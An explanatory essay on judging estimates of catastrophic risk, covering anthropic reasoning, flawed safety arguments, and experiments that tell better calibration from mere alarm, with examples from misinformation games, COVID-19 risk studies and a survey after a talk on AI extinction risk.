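A toy model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) has one possible catastrophe and some chance of surviving it. An example with the same structure shows what is in dispute. Suppose the probability of a supervolcanic eruption in some past period was either 50% or 5%, and an eruption would have had a 90% chance of ending humanity. We are alive, and geologists find no trace of an eruption.

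| | If eruptions had a 50% chance | If they had a 5% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 0.55 | 0.955 | 1.74 |
| No eruption, given that humanity survives | 0.909 | 0.995 | 1.09 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.90 |

If survival counts as evidence, our evidence is 1.9 times as likely under the lower probability. We learn almost nothing from the clean geological record if we take survival as given, because only the middle row is left.

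Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survival does count as evidence. The top row makes frequent eruptions less credible, the middle row makes the quiet past less informative than it seems, and together they give the same result as ordinary counting. Thomas says that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and that it doesn't matter in itself that we couldn't have had different evidence. In his analogy, catching only big fish with a wide-holed net normally shows nothing about whether the pond has small ones. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the wide holes are themselves evidence that there are no small fish. Our long survival may similarly be evidence that catastrophes are rare, since it is more likely if they are.

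This seems right for a single planet that might have ended up with no observers. It is less obvious in a universe so large that somebody was bound to survive somewhere, because we then also have to decide whether the fact that *we* are among the survivors is evidence.

The bound on natural extinction doesn't depend much on the answer. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recalculated it on the assumption that only species that develop science can ask the question. If extinction typically came within 1,000 years, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so within about 1,000 years, but humans took much longer. In the simplest model, where science depends on one chance event, the correction loosens the bound by less than a factor of two.

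The correction becomes severe only if science could hardly have developed in less than about 200,000 years. The researchers find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

For some hazards, physicists can calculate a probability without any record of disasters, and the answer is often tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should adopt such a number as it stands. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and let $A$ mean that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Then

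$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A).$$

A safety report supplies only $P(X \mid A)$. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it does. The total is

$$0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6},$$

or one in a million, which is a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

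The chance of a flaw isn't enough by itself to raise the total much. If the catastrophe had only a one-in-a-million chance of happening when the argument fails, the total would be two in a billion, hardly different from the report's figure. Nobody knows how to estimate the chance of catastrophe when the argument fails, but there is at least some evidence about how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In hospitals, where staff have good reason to be careful, about 1 to 2% of drug doses are wrong.

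Their main example is the particle colliders that some people feared would destroy the Earth. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert everything they touched. A safety analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, but its argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of failing.

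Part of the safety case was that natural collisions of the same kind had never destroyed the Earth. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom objected that this overlooked observer selection. They offered a different argument, based on how late the Earth formed, which put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year. Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, then pointed out that the new argument wrongly assumed disasters could stop a planet from forming as easily as they could destroy one, which makes no sense for asteroids or strangelets. Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent in their revised paper, and use the formation date only for the collapse of space itself, where the assumption is more reasonable. If Thomas is right about survival, the original argument may not have overlooked observer selection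 after all. This dispute is better evidence for Ord and colleagues' point than any retraction rate, since experts still disagree about which of the arguments contained the mistake.

Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which critics thought might produce a black hole. If, for illustration, society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million, given the 6.5 billion people alive at the time. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no good argument for a number that low, and concluded that the safety assessment shouldn't end with the existing report.

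They didn't claim that the collider was dangerous, and they praised the report for stacking up separate arguments. Black holes should evaporate. If they don't, the ones that cosmic rays create should be unable to shed their electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped them long ago. If that is wrong too, the survival of dense stars shows that any black hole would grow too slowly to matter. A flaw in one argument leaves the others standing. (The collider has since run for years without incident, but that can't distinguish a risk of one in ten million from zero.)

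For an evaluator, the formula matters mostly when the estimated risk is very small. A participant who reads that a risk is one in a billion and answers one in a million may have reasoned well. But a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would barely change an estimate of 1%, so it can't justify raising that estimate to 5%.

### Nuclear terrorism and the limits of modelling

Without a historical record or reliable physics, analysts can still build a model, but its output may depend almost entirely on guesses. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) reports that expert estimates of the annual probability of a nuclear terrorist attack span nine orders of magnitude, from one in three billion to more than one in two.

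Many of these models divide an attack into steps, such as obtaining nuclear material, smuggling it, building a bomb and delivering it, and multiply the probabilities. Small disagreements about each step therefore compound. If an attack has twenty steps, each with a one-in-three chance of success, the overall probability is about 1 in 3.5 billion. Raising the chance of each step to two in three makes the overall probability about 1 in 3,300, roughly a million times higher.

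The estimates for each step rest on very little evidence. Downes and Hobbs discuss a well-known model by Matthew Bunn, which gave a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within a decade. It assumed that a group trying to buy nuclear material on the black market had a 20% chance of success, based on two groups that had both tried and failed. Terrorists also adapt. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but hostage-taking and assassination attempts rose. An analyst would need to know a group's overall plan to estimate how likely it is to try a particular route, and that plan is what the model was supposed to reveal.

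Downes and Hobbs therefore call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning there is so little relevant data that no analyst, however skilled, can attach a meaningful probability to it. They still find the models useful, because analysts who use them have to state their assumptions and can see which ones they disagree about.

The absence of an attack since Bunn published the model in 2006 doesn't help much either. The model's figure implied about a 50% chance of two decades without an attack, while the lowest estimate made that practically certain. Those 20 years therefore favor the lowest estimate by only a factor of two, though the two estimates differ by a factor of a hundred million.

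The highest estimate, from 2004, has fared worse. If an attack had at least a one-in-two chance every year, the chance of none by now would be less than one in four million. But if the estimate was one in two per *decade*, the chance of none would be about one in five, so an evaluator should check the time period before concluding that the estimate was wrong.

### Which numbers can an evaluator use?

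| Hazard | What history and models provide | Use as a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact over 140 m or 1 km | About 0.5–0.9% or 0.016% per century | A point, give or take a factor of several |
| Extinction from all natural causes | At most 0.7% per century | An upper bound |
| Collider disasters | A tiny probability if the argument is sound | A bound that holds only if the argument does |
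| Nuclear war | At most about 3.7% a year | An upper bound, but too loose to be useful |
| Extinction from a pandemic | The natural bound, for diseases that modern life hasn't made worse | A bound for natural disease, nothing for engineered disease |
| Nuclear terrorism, extinction from AI | Models that depend on their authors' guesses | None |

The point estimates are for impacts, not for the end of humanity, so they are mainly useful as control risks for testing whether a programme improves judgment in general. Under the natural bound, natural causes can account for at most 0.7 percentage points of anyone's estimate for this century, whether the total is 1% or 5%. The organisers of the weekend course can therefore show that a participant who reaches 5% by giving asteroids and volcanoes 3% is mistaken, but no historical record can show that 3% for AI is too high or too low.

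## How can "better calibrated" be told from "more alarmed"?

The organisers of the weekend course can't compare participants' 5% with the true risk of extinction, but they can ask participants, before and after the course, about a few control risks, meaning risks of known frequency that the course doesn't cover. If people's estimates rise for everything, from asteroid strikes to lightning, the course has probably alarmed them. If their estimates for the control risks move closer to the real frequencies, some rising and others falling, it has probably improved their judgment.

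A shift moves all the estimates up or down together, while a gain in discrimination raises the estimates for more likely events relative to those for less likely ones. Most real changes will mix the two, and an evaluator who looks only at the estimate for extinction can't tell them apart.

### Two programmes that triple the same estimate

Programmes A and B start with identical participants, who estimate the probability of three control risks and one catastrophe of unknown probability. (The two higher true rates below are roughly the chances per century of an impact by an asteroid over 1 km and over 140 m wide.)

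| | True rate | Before | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest control | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middle control | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Commonest control | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 3 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Unknown catastrophe | ? | 1 in 100 | 3 in 100 | 3 in 100 |
| Mean error on the controls | | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Slope on the controls | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

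The errors are again distances in orders of magnitude, $|\log_{10} p_i - \log_{10} t_i|$, where $t_i$ is the true rate of control risk $i$ and $p_i$ is the estimate. Before either programme, the three errors are 2, 1 and 0, which average 1.0. Programme A triples every estimate, which adds $\log_{10} 3 \approx 0.48$ to each error. Programme B leaves errors of 1, 0.48 and 0.

The slope is the $b$ in the line that best fits the controls,

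$$\log_{10} p = a + b \log_{10} t.$$

With a slope of 1, participants assign ten times the probability to a risk that is ten times as likely. With a slope of 0.5 they assign it only about 3.2 times the probability, and with 0.75 about 5.6 times. So B's participants, unlike A's, have become better at telling large risks from small ones.

Both programmes tripled the estimate for the catastrophe, from 1% to 3%, but only B's participants now rank it above the most common control, which has a true chance of 1%. Before the programmes, participants gave both events 1%. A's participants now give both 3%, so they are making the same comparison with bigger numbers. B's participants still give the control 1%. If we assume that participants misjudge the catastrophe in the same way as the controls, we can use each group's fitted line to convert the 3% estimate into a true rate. The result is about 4.4%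 for B's participants, while for A's it is still 1%, as it was before the programme.

The choice of measure matters a lot. All three sets of estimates rank the controls correctly, so A and B would both get perfect scores on a test of ranking alone. Measuring the gap between the rarest and the most common control in percentage points would be worse. That gap was 0.99 points at the start, 2.97 after A and 1.00 after B, so an evaluator who used it to measure discrimination would conclude that A had tripled discrimination and B had barely changed it.

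### Does the improvement carry over?

All of this assumes that people who get better at judging the controls also get better at judging the unknown catastrophe. The assumption could fail if, for example, Programme B consisted of an hour memorising accident statistics followed by a frightening film about pandemics. The statistics would improve people's answers on the controls, and the film would independently triple their estimate for the catastrophe.

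This is why the controls have to be risks that the course doesn't teach. If the organisers want to use some known risks as teaching examples, they can split their list in half, teach one half and test on the other, and swap the halves for a random half of the participants. They can then make the test gradually harder, so that someone who has learned about lightning and car accidents is tested on bee stings, then on dam failures, then on events that haven't happened yet. If the improvement shrinks at each step, there is little reason to expect any of it to extend to estimates of human extinction. If it doesn't shrink, the assumption is more plausible, although nobody will ever observe whether the improvement extends that far.

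Events that haven't happened yet make especially good controls, because nobody can look up the answer. In August 2023, Chiba, Haganuma and colleagues (2026), in *COVID-19 risk perceptions after the end of the public health emergency*, asked 5,000 residents of Japan how likely they were to catch the disease within a month. They later used surveillance data to estimate the actual risk at 2.72%. About 39% of respondents had said 5% or more, and 14% had said less than 0.001%. A message that raised every answer would have made the low estimates more accurate and the high ones less accurate.

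### Games that make people doubt everything

Misinformation researchers have had a very similar argument about programmes meant to make people less likely to believe fake news. For a long time, they usually tested these programmes by checking whether belief in fake headlines fell. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, point out that a programme could pass this test by making people distrust all news. Such a programme could easily do more harm than good, since most of the news people see is true.

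They recommend showing people both true and false items and using the difference between the two as the main result. They then recommend looking at each kind of item separately, because a programme that raises belief in both true and false news could get the same score as one that lowers belief in both. The equivalent for catastrophes would be to report the slope first and then the change in each estimate.

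The best-known case is *Bad News*, a free online game in which players pose as producers of misinformation and learn techniques such as impersonating people and spreading conspiracy theories. Early studies found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards, and the game's designers compared the effect to a vaccine. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game. It found that, where the true and fake items were comparable, players had become more likely to call both kinds false but no better at telling them apart.

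Their method avoids a problem with subtracting one average from another. Suppose a reader scores each headline for how true it seems and believes those that score above a cut-off. Suppose also that the scores for true and fake headlines form two bell curves, one standard deviation apart.

| | Believes true headlines | Believes fake headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cut-off | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
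| High cut-off | 16% | 2% | 14 points |

The reader's ability is the same in both rows. A true headline has a 76% chance of scoring higher than a fake one, wherever the cut-off is. But the difference in belief drops from 38 points to 14 because the reader has become more sceptical. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham therefore compared people's answers across all possible cut-offs.

Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, then ran four new experiments with 353 students in total, half of whom played *Bad News* and half Tetris. In every experiment, *Bad News* lowered belief in false tweets, as the original study had found. It also lowered belief in true tweets by almost as much (0.51 standard deviations, compared with 0.58 for false ones). Only one of the four teams found a significantly larger effect on the false tweets.

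It is still unclear whether the game changed what players believed. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* raises the possibility that players felt the same way about the tweets as before and only used the rating scale differently. Participants in Programme A might likewise have only picked up a habit of writing bigger numbers from a lecturer who used them.

In reply, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, using the same general approach as the critics. They found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis. The new analysis uses much more data than the earlier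 one, but pooling games with videos could hide a game that doesn't work, and it doesn't fix faults in the original experiments.

One such fault turned up in an Indian study of 1,002 people, which had reported one of the clearest gains from *Bad News*. Everyone in the study rated one set of headlines before playing and a different set afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the procedure online with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. The gain fell from 0.45 standard deviations to 0.04, which could easily be chance. (Their sample was too small to rule out a very slight benefit, and each set had only two true headlines.)

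Seabrooke and colleagues also explain why the game's first evaluation seemed to show better discrimination. The true headlines it used had been widely reported, so participants rated them close to the top of the scale before they played. The fake headlines were made up, and participants were much less certain about them. An evaluator of a course on catastrophes could make the same mistake by choosing control risks that everyone already knows, or by asking about easier ones at the end.

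Feedback may improve the games. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, by Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, reports better results when players also practise on examples and learn which ones they got wrong. But in one of the experiments, according to Seabrooke and colleagues' summary, the exercises improved discrimination by only 0.06 standard deviations. Feedback requires someone to know the right answers, so a course on extinction could offer it for the control risks but not for extinction itself.

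### What else a trial needs

Control risks wouldn't protect the organisers from regression to the mean, one of the most common causes of false results. Suppose everyone in a town puts the probability of extinction at 1% on half of all days and 9% on the other half. The organisers survey the town and invite the people who said 1%, because they seem to need the course most. When the organisers ask again on Sunday evening, half of these people say 9% and the average is 5%, even if the course had no effect.

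The organisers can solve this with a control group. They can accept twice as many applicants as they have places, pick half at random for this month's course, and survey everyone on the same days. If both groups' estimates rise from 1% to 5%, the course didn't cause the rise. The control group also shows the effect of answering the same questions twice. In Graham and colleagues' experiments, even the people who played Tetris were slightly more sceptical of the tweets the second time.

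The organisers could also ask about a decoy, a catastrophe that nobody has good reason to expect, such as a mysterious signal from the Sun that makes all humans infertile. Participants' estimates of its probability shouldn't rise much during a course on pandemics and nuclear war, so a large rise would suggest that the course makes people believe in disasters generally. If participants multiplied their estimate for extinction by five and their estimate for the decoy by two, the general effect would account for a factor of two, leaving a factor of 2.5 that is specific to extinction. A small rise in the decoy estimate can be reasonable, since someone who discovers one danger they had overlooked might well suspect others. The organisers should tell participants afterwards that they invented the decoy, as Seabrooke and colleagues did with their fake headlines.

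Alarm is a rise in concern that doesn't depend on whether the evidence supports it. A more direct experiment would therefore compare two lectures with the same length, speaker and tone, one presenting good evidence and the other bad evidence. If both raise participants' estimates by the same amount, participants are responding to something other than the evidence. The obvious candidates are the speaker's manner and the subject itself.

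A simpler test is to give both sides equal time. Half the participants hear the case for worrying first, and half hear the case against it first. If a course raises estimates only when participants don't hear the opposing case, it probably does so by leaving out relevant considerations. Estimates needn't end up where they began, because good judges will move towards a side that has much better evidence.

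An evaluator should also check whether estimates move in both directions, since a course that corrects overestimates as well as underestimates should lower some people's numbers. But estimates can also move both ways when people copy the lecturer's number, so the same pattern should appear on control questions for which the lecturer gave no number.

Finally, the organisers should ask again some weeks later. Fear from a vivid film and the wish to please the organisers may both have faded by then. Asking again shows whether a change lasts but not whether it was right, because a false belief can also last for years.

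How people react also depends on timing. In the Japanese study, Chiba and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups one of four real news items, three pessimistic and one reassuring. None had a detectable effect on people's estimates of their own risk. A similar experiment four months earlier, just before the government officially ended the emergency, had found large effects from pessimistic news. A course that works at one time may therefore have no effect a few months later.

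### When everyone could see the change coming

Suppose a participant says 1% on Friday and adds, "I expect I'll be saying 5% by Sunday." There is something wrong with that. If $p_0$ is the estimate before the course and $p_1$ is the estimate after it, a coherent person who expects to learn from the course must have

$$\mathbb{E}[p_1] = p_0.$$

This is the same weighted averaging that an evaluator can use to check answers about an early indicator. Here it is applied to every estimate the person might hold on Sunday. Someone who is sure that good evidence for 5% is coming already has a reason to say 5%.

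The rule allows people to expect to change their minds, as long as the expected changes average to zero. A participant at 1% might think there is a 20% chance that the lecture will be convincing and move them to 4%, and an 80% chance that it won't and they will drop to 0.25%. The average is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 1%. This participant will probably end up less worried, but has a small chance of ending up much more worried.

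A rise in estimates at one course isn't suspicious in itself, because everyone hears the same lecture and should move up together if it contains surprisingly good evidence. It becomes suspicious if the course raises estimates every time and the participants know this before they arrive, yet still start at 1%. They might have a good reason to start there if they don't expect the course to teach them anything. For the same reason, someone who knows that three drinks will make them confident of driving home safely shouldn't feel confident now. But participants who think of the course this way should also try to resist its effect on their estimates.

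The rule restricts only what a person can expect of their own estimate. Someone with more information can predict how another person's estimate will change, and the organisers often know things that participants don't. A doctor who has seen a scan can predict that the patient will become more worried, and neither of them is being irrational. Similarly, a lecturer can predict that newcomers will raise their estimates after they learn how cheaply a laboratory can order DNA.

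The exception is weaker if the lecturer chose the facts for their effect. A lecturer who would have found something frightening to say whatever the evidence was gives the audience little reason to update. The exception also doesn't cover people who already know the material, because they have much less to learn. The organisers can therefore record how familiar each participant is with the subject and ask everyone on Friday to predict their Sunday estimate. If someone's estimate is 1% but they predict 5% for Sunday, the organisers can ask why before the first lecture.

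### A public talk at Harvard

Few programmes about extinction have published enough data to apply these tests. One exception is a talk at Harvard in March 2026 by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after. The event began with a talk of about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then interviewed Soares for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

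About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both surveys. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely without outside interference. People chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 50% | 70% |
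| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Mean confidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. Kestin and Soares calculate that these counts are 3,734 times as likely if people had the observed tendency to move up as if moving up and moving down were equally likely. That is strong evidence that the answers went up, but it doesn't show why, because a rise caused by good arguments would produce the same ratio as one caused by fear.

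Kestin and Soares argue that the changes reflect genuine updating, partly because people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29). But this doesn't clearly support their view over the alternative, since a rousing speech with no evidence could also leave people more worried and more sure of themselves. A debiasing programme should try to reduce misplaced confidence, so extra confidence counts in its favour only if accuracy has gone up too.

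The results by familiarity are more informative:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This roughly fits the exception for missing information, since the people with the most to learn changed the most. Two people account for the whole fall among the experts, so that fall may mean nothing. But newcomers and well-informed people gave similar estimates before the talk, and afterwards the people who had known less gave higher ones (a correlation of −0.25). If the talk had mostly told the newcomers what the others already knew, we would expect the two groups to have stayed close together.

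This pattern fits the idea that newcomers heard a strong case but hadn't yet heard the best replies. It could also mean that the talk was better than anything the others had heard, but that the others were too set in their views to be persuaded. We can't tell which from the familiarity ratings, because people rated themselves and did so after the event.

The survey has none of the other safeguards. It had no control group, no control or decoy risk and no later follow-up, and the speaker was one of the two people who reported the results. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to attend, and that people may have felt some pressure to give higher answers after such a talk, although the survey was anonymous. Kestin's objections were a real attempt at balance, but Soares was there to answer them, and nobody gave an equally long talk for the other side.

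The answer ranges could also hide some changes and exaggerate others. The lowest range, "under 5%", contained both the superforecasters' and the experts' medians for extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament. Someone who went from 0.01% to 4% would have counted as unchanged, while someone who went from 59% to 61% would have counted as moving up by 20 points.

The survey doesn't show whether the talk misled the audience. If their initial 50% was too low, the rise was an improvement, but the results would look the same if 50% was already too high. With very little extra effort, we could have learned much more from just three questions about control risks, one decoy and an email a month later.

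### When researchers know the answer

During the COVID-19 pandemic, psychologists could study a frightening risk they could measure. If 1.6% of the people in a county have the virus, the chance that at least one person in a group of $n$ has it is $1 - 0.984^n$, assuming the group is a random sample. That comes to 8% for five people, 33% for 25 and over 99% for 500. Researchers could therefore ask people to guess the risk and then show them how far off they were.

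*Pairing facts with imagined consequences improves pandemic-related risk perception* (Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 735 Americans. According to Bates, in *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*, the researchers first split participants into four groups. One group imagined hosting a dinner party for their own friends and relatives at which a guest turned out to be infected. Another imagined this happening to a stranger. A third read about rabbits that fell ill after eating spoiled food, and the last did no exercise. Participants then estimated the chance of meeting an infected person in local groups of 5 to 500 people, and got feedback based on the latest figures for their county.

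People who had underestimated the local risk became warier of everyday activities such as eating in restaurants, while people who had overestimated it became more relaxed about 12 of the 15 activities. The size of the gap between the guessed and actual risk, which the researchers call prediction error, drove the change, and the effects were still there one to three weeks later. This is very different from the result at Harvard. The programme raised or lowered people's concern depending on which way they had been wrong, which a programme that only alarmed people couldn't do.

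The evidence is imperfect. All four groups seem to have received the feedback, so comparing them shows the effect of adding the imagination exercise, not the effect of the feedback. Some of the movement towards the middle could be regression to the mean. The researchers also measured the change on a scale of how risky each activity felt. That scale has no right answer, so they could show that people moved in the right direction but not that they stopped in the right place.

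A companion study by the same team illustrates how people can become more alarmed without becoming better calibrated. *Risks, real and imagined* (Bulley and Schacter, 2021) describes its results for 546 adults aged 18 to 81. Older people who had imagined the dinner party saw more risk in everyday activities at the follow-up than other older people did, and reported reading more about local risk levels, but their estimates of the risk were no more accurate. Bulley and Schacter warn that these participants may have become more cautious regardless of the real risk. Bulley and Schacter also note that imagining a pleasant trip can lower people's sense of the risk, which suggests that the scene people picture can matter as much as the facts.

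A later field study, *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* (Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), collected responses from 11,169 users of a website that showed the risk at events of various sizes. Users tended to overestimate the risk at small events and underestimate it at large ones, which is the same fault as the shallow slope in the example of the two programmes. A message that raised every estimate would have made people more accurate about large events, such as graduation ceremonies, but less accurate about small ones, such as visits to coffee shops.

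After they saw the risk map, users said they were less willing to attend events, especially large ones, which is the right pattern since larger events are riskier. However, the website's survey had no control group, and it asked users only once whether they were now "more or less willing" to go. That question invites people to report a change even if there was none.

Messages meant to make people's judgments of risk more accurate may not do so. The Behavioural Insights Team tested four such messages about COVID-19 on 3,200 adults in England, and each raised perceived risk on average. Among people who saw no guidance, 21% thought they were likely to catch the virus in the next few months, which the team already considered too high. Among those who saw one of the messages, 25% thought so. Only one message, a personalised risk score, lowered perceived risk among very cautious people and raised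 it among people who took few precautions, the two groups the team cared about most.

Personal feedback also did well in a more recent trial with a proper comparison. *Personalized feedback about immunity corrects risk misestimation and motivates vaccination* (Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback on how well protected people were likely to be against COVID-19, in a sample of 882. The feedback brought perceived risk closer to real risk by 0.35 standard deviations, while a widely used message from a national public health organisation had no effect. The changes in belief were still there two months later.

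In all the successes, the researchers could give each person a number, which they can't do for extinction. The organisers of the weekend course could use the same method for their control risks and then see whether estimates of extinction also change. If people who learned that they overrate rare dangers lowered their estimate of extinction, and people who learned that they underrate them raised it, that would show that they had applied the lesson to extinction. They might still be wrong to do so, since someone can overrate lightning and underrate engineered pandemics.

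### Programmes that reassure

Everything so far applies equally to programmes that make people less worried. A hypothetical Programme C teaches the same participants that the media exaggerate disasters, which leads them to divide every estimate by ten. Their estimates for the three controls become 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and their estimate for the unknown catastrophe falls from 1% to 0.1%.

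Programme C reduces the mean error on the controls from 1.0 to 0.7, but the slope is still 0.5, so participants are no better at telling large risks from small ones. The error fell only because the evaluator happened to choose controls that people overestimated. With controls that people underestimate, Programme C would have increased the error and Programme A would have reduced it. A fair test of both programmes needs some controls of each kind.

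After the expected-value training, people put the probability of extinction at 5% instead of 12%. Because there were no controls, we can't tell whether they had become better at judging risk or had just learned to give lower estimates.

A reassuring programme also needs a different decoy, a well-documented danger that the programme doesn't mention. People's estimates of that danger should therefore stay the same. *Bad News* seems to have failed a similar test in several studies, when it lowered belief in true headlines. A course on failed prophecies of doom could likewise leave people sceptical of every warning, including well-founded ones.

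Some reassurance makes people more accurate. *Fact boxes that inform individual decisions* reports that people gave lower, more accurate numerical estimates of COVID-19 risk after studying short tables of facts about vaccination. The average estimate fell from 327 in 1,000 to 248 in one version, and estimates for influenza fell from 257 to 190. Both fell by about a quarter, which could have happened because people learned the figures for each disease or because they scaled down all their risk estimates. Fear of COVID-19 hardly changed (5.8 before, 6.0 after), so an evaluator who asked only about feelings would have missed the effect.

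Early in the pandemic, a message that the virus was less deadly than people thought would have been right about the young but dangerously wrong about the old. In March 2020, Abel, Byker and Carpenter (*Socially Optimal Mistakes?*, 2020) asked 928 Americans how many people in each age group would die if they caught the virus. Participants overestimated the danger to young people about tenfold. For people in their seventies and over eighty, the median answer was less than half the real figure. The true risk rises exponentially with age, but participants' estimates rose in something closer to a straight line.

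Abel and colleagues also found that correcting people's estimate of a single risk can have side effects. When they told participants only their own risk, which was usually lower than they had feared, the share who watched a video on how to protect older people fell by 9 percentage points. When they added the risk to older people, that fall disappeared, and participants became almost 7 percentage points more likely to donate to a COVID-19 emergency fund.

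## Can concern be judged by decisions instead of probabilities?

Two passengers can disagree a thousandfold about the chance of a car crash and still agree that they should fasten their seat belts, because doing so takes almost no effort and could save their lives. Concern about a catastrophe may likewise be good enough if it leads to action that makes sense at every probability the evidence can't rule out. An evaluator could then assess people who say 1% and people who say 5% without finding out who is right.

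### The break-even probability

Suppose a disaster has probability $p$ of happening in a given year if we do nothing new, and would cause a loss $L$. A measure costs $C$ a year and removes a fraction $r$ of the risk. On average it prevents a loss of $prL$ a year, so it is worth its cost if $p$ is above the break-even probability

$$p^* = \frac{C}{rL}.$$

Say that the measure costs $1 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk of a billion deaths. If preventing each death is worth $10 million, which is in the same range as the figures US regulators use, then $L$ is $10^{16}$ dollars and

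$$p^* = \frac{10^9}{0.1 \times 10^{16}} = 10^{-6},$$

or one in a million a year. One person may put the risk at 1 in 10,000 a year and another at 1 in 100, but both should support the measure. Their disagreement matters again if the measure costs more:

| Annual cost | Break-even probability | Person who says 1 in 10,000 | Person who says 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | Supports | Supports |
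| $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | Opposes | Supports |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 10 | Opposes | Opposes |

The weekend course raised its participants' estimate of the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 5%, or from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000 a year if the risk is constant. If extinction means eight billion deaths and, as before, a measure removes a tenth of the risk, this should change their minds only about measures that cost between roughly $800 billion and $4 trillion a year. They already had reason to support anything cheaper. The gap between question formats matters much more, because someone who really believes that the risk is 1 in 15 million should refuse to pay more than about $5 million a year.

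(Members of the public who said how likely extinction would have to be to become society's top priority were also naming a kind of break-even probability, but without a particular measure or price in mind.)

### Disagreements about the other numbers

People who agree about the probability can still disagree about $r$ and $L$. For the $1 billion measure, the break-even probability could be almost anything:

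| Assumption | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Preventing a death is worth $1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| The measure removes only a thousandth of the risk | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both of these changes | 1 in 1,000 |
| The disaster also prevents a trillion future lives, valued equally | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

The value of $L$ is odd even before we count future generations. A billion deaths at $10 million each come to roughly 80 times what the world produces in a year, so nobody could pay that much to prevent them. It may be better to compare lives with lives. The formula also compares a measure only with doing nothing, and there may be better ways to spend the money. Suppose the same $1 billion a year could save 200,000 people from malaria, at $5,000 each. The measure against the disaster prevents $p \times 100$ million deaths a year on average, so it saves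 more lives than malaria prevention only if $p$ is above 1 in 500. This is 2,000 times the original threshold, and our two people disagree again.

A measure can also backfire. Suppose a restriction on risky research has a 60% chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a tenth, by driving the work to places with weaker safeguards. Then $r$ averages 0.02, and the break-even probability is five times what it would be if the restriction were certain to remove a tenth. If the two chances are equal, $r$ averages zero and no probability of catastrophe would justify the restriction.

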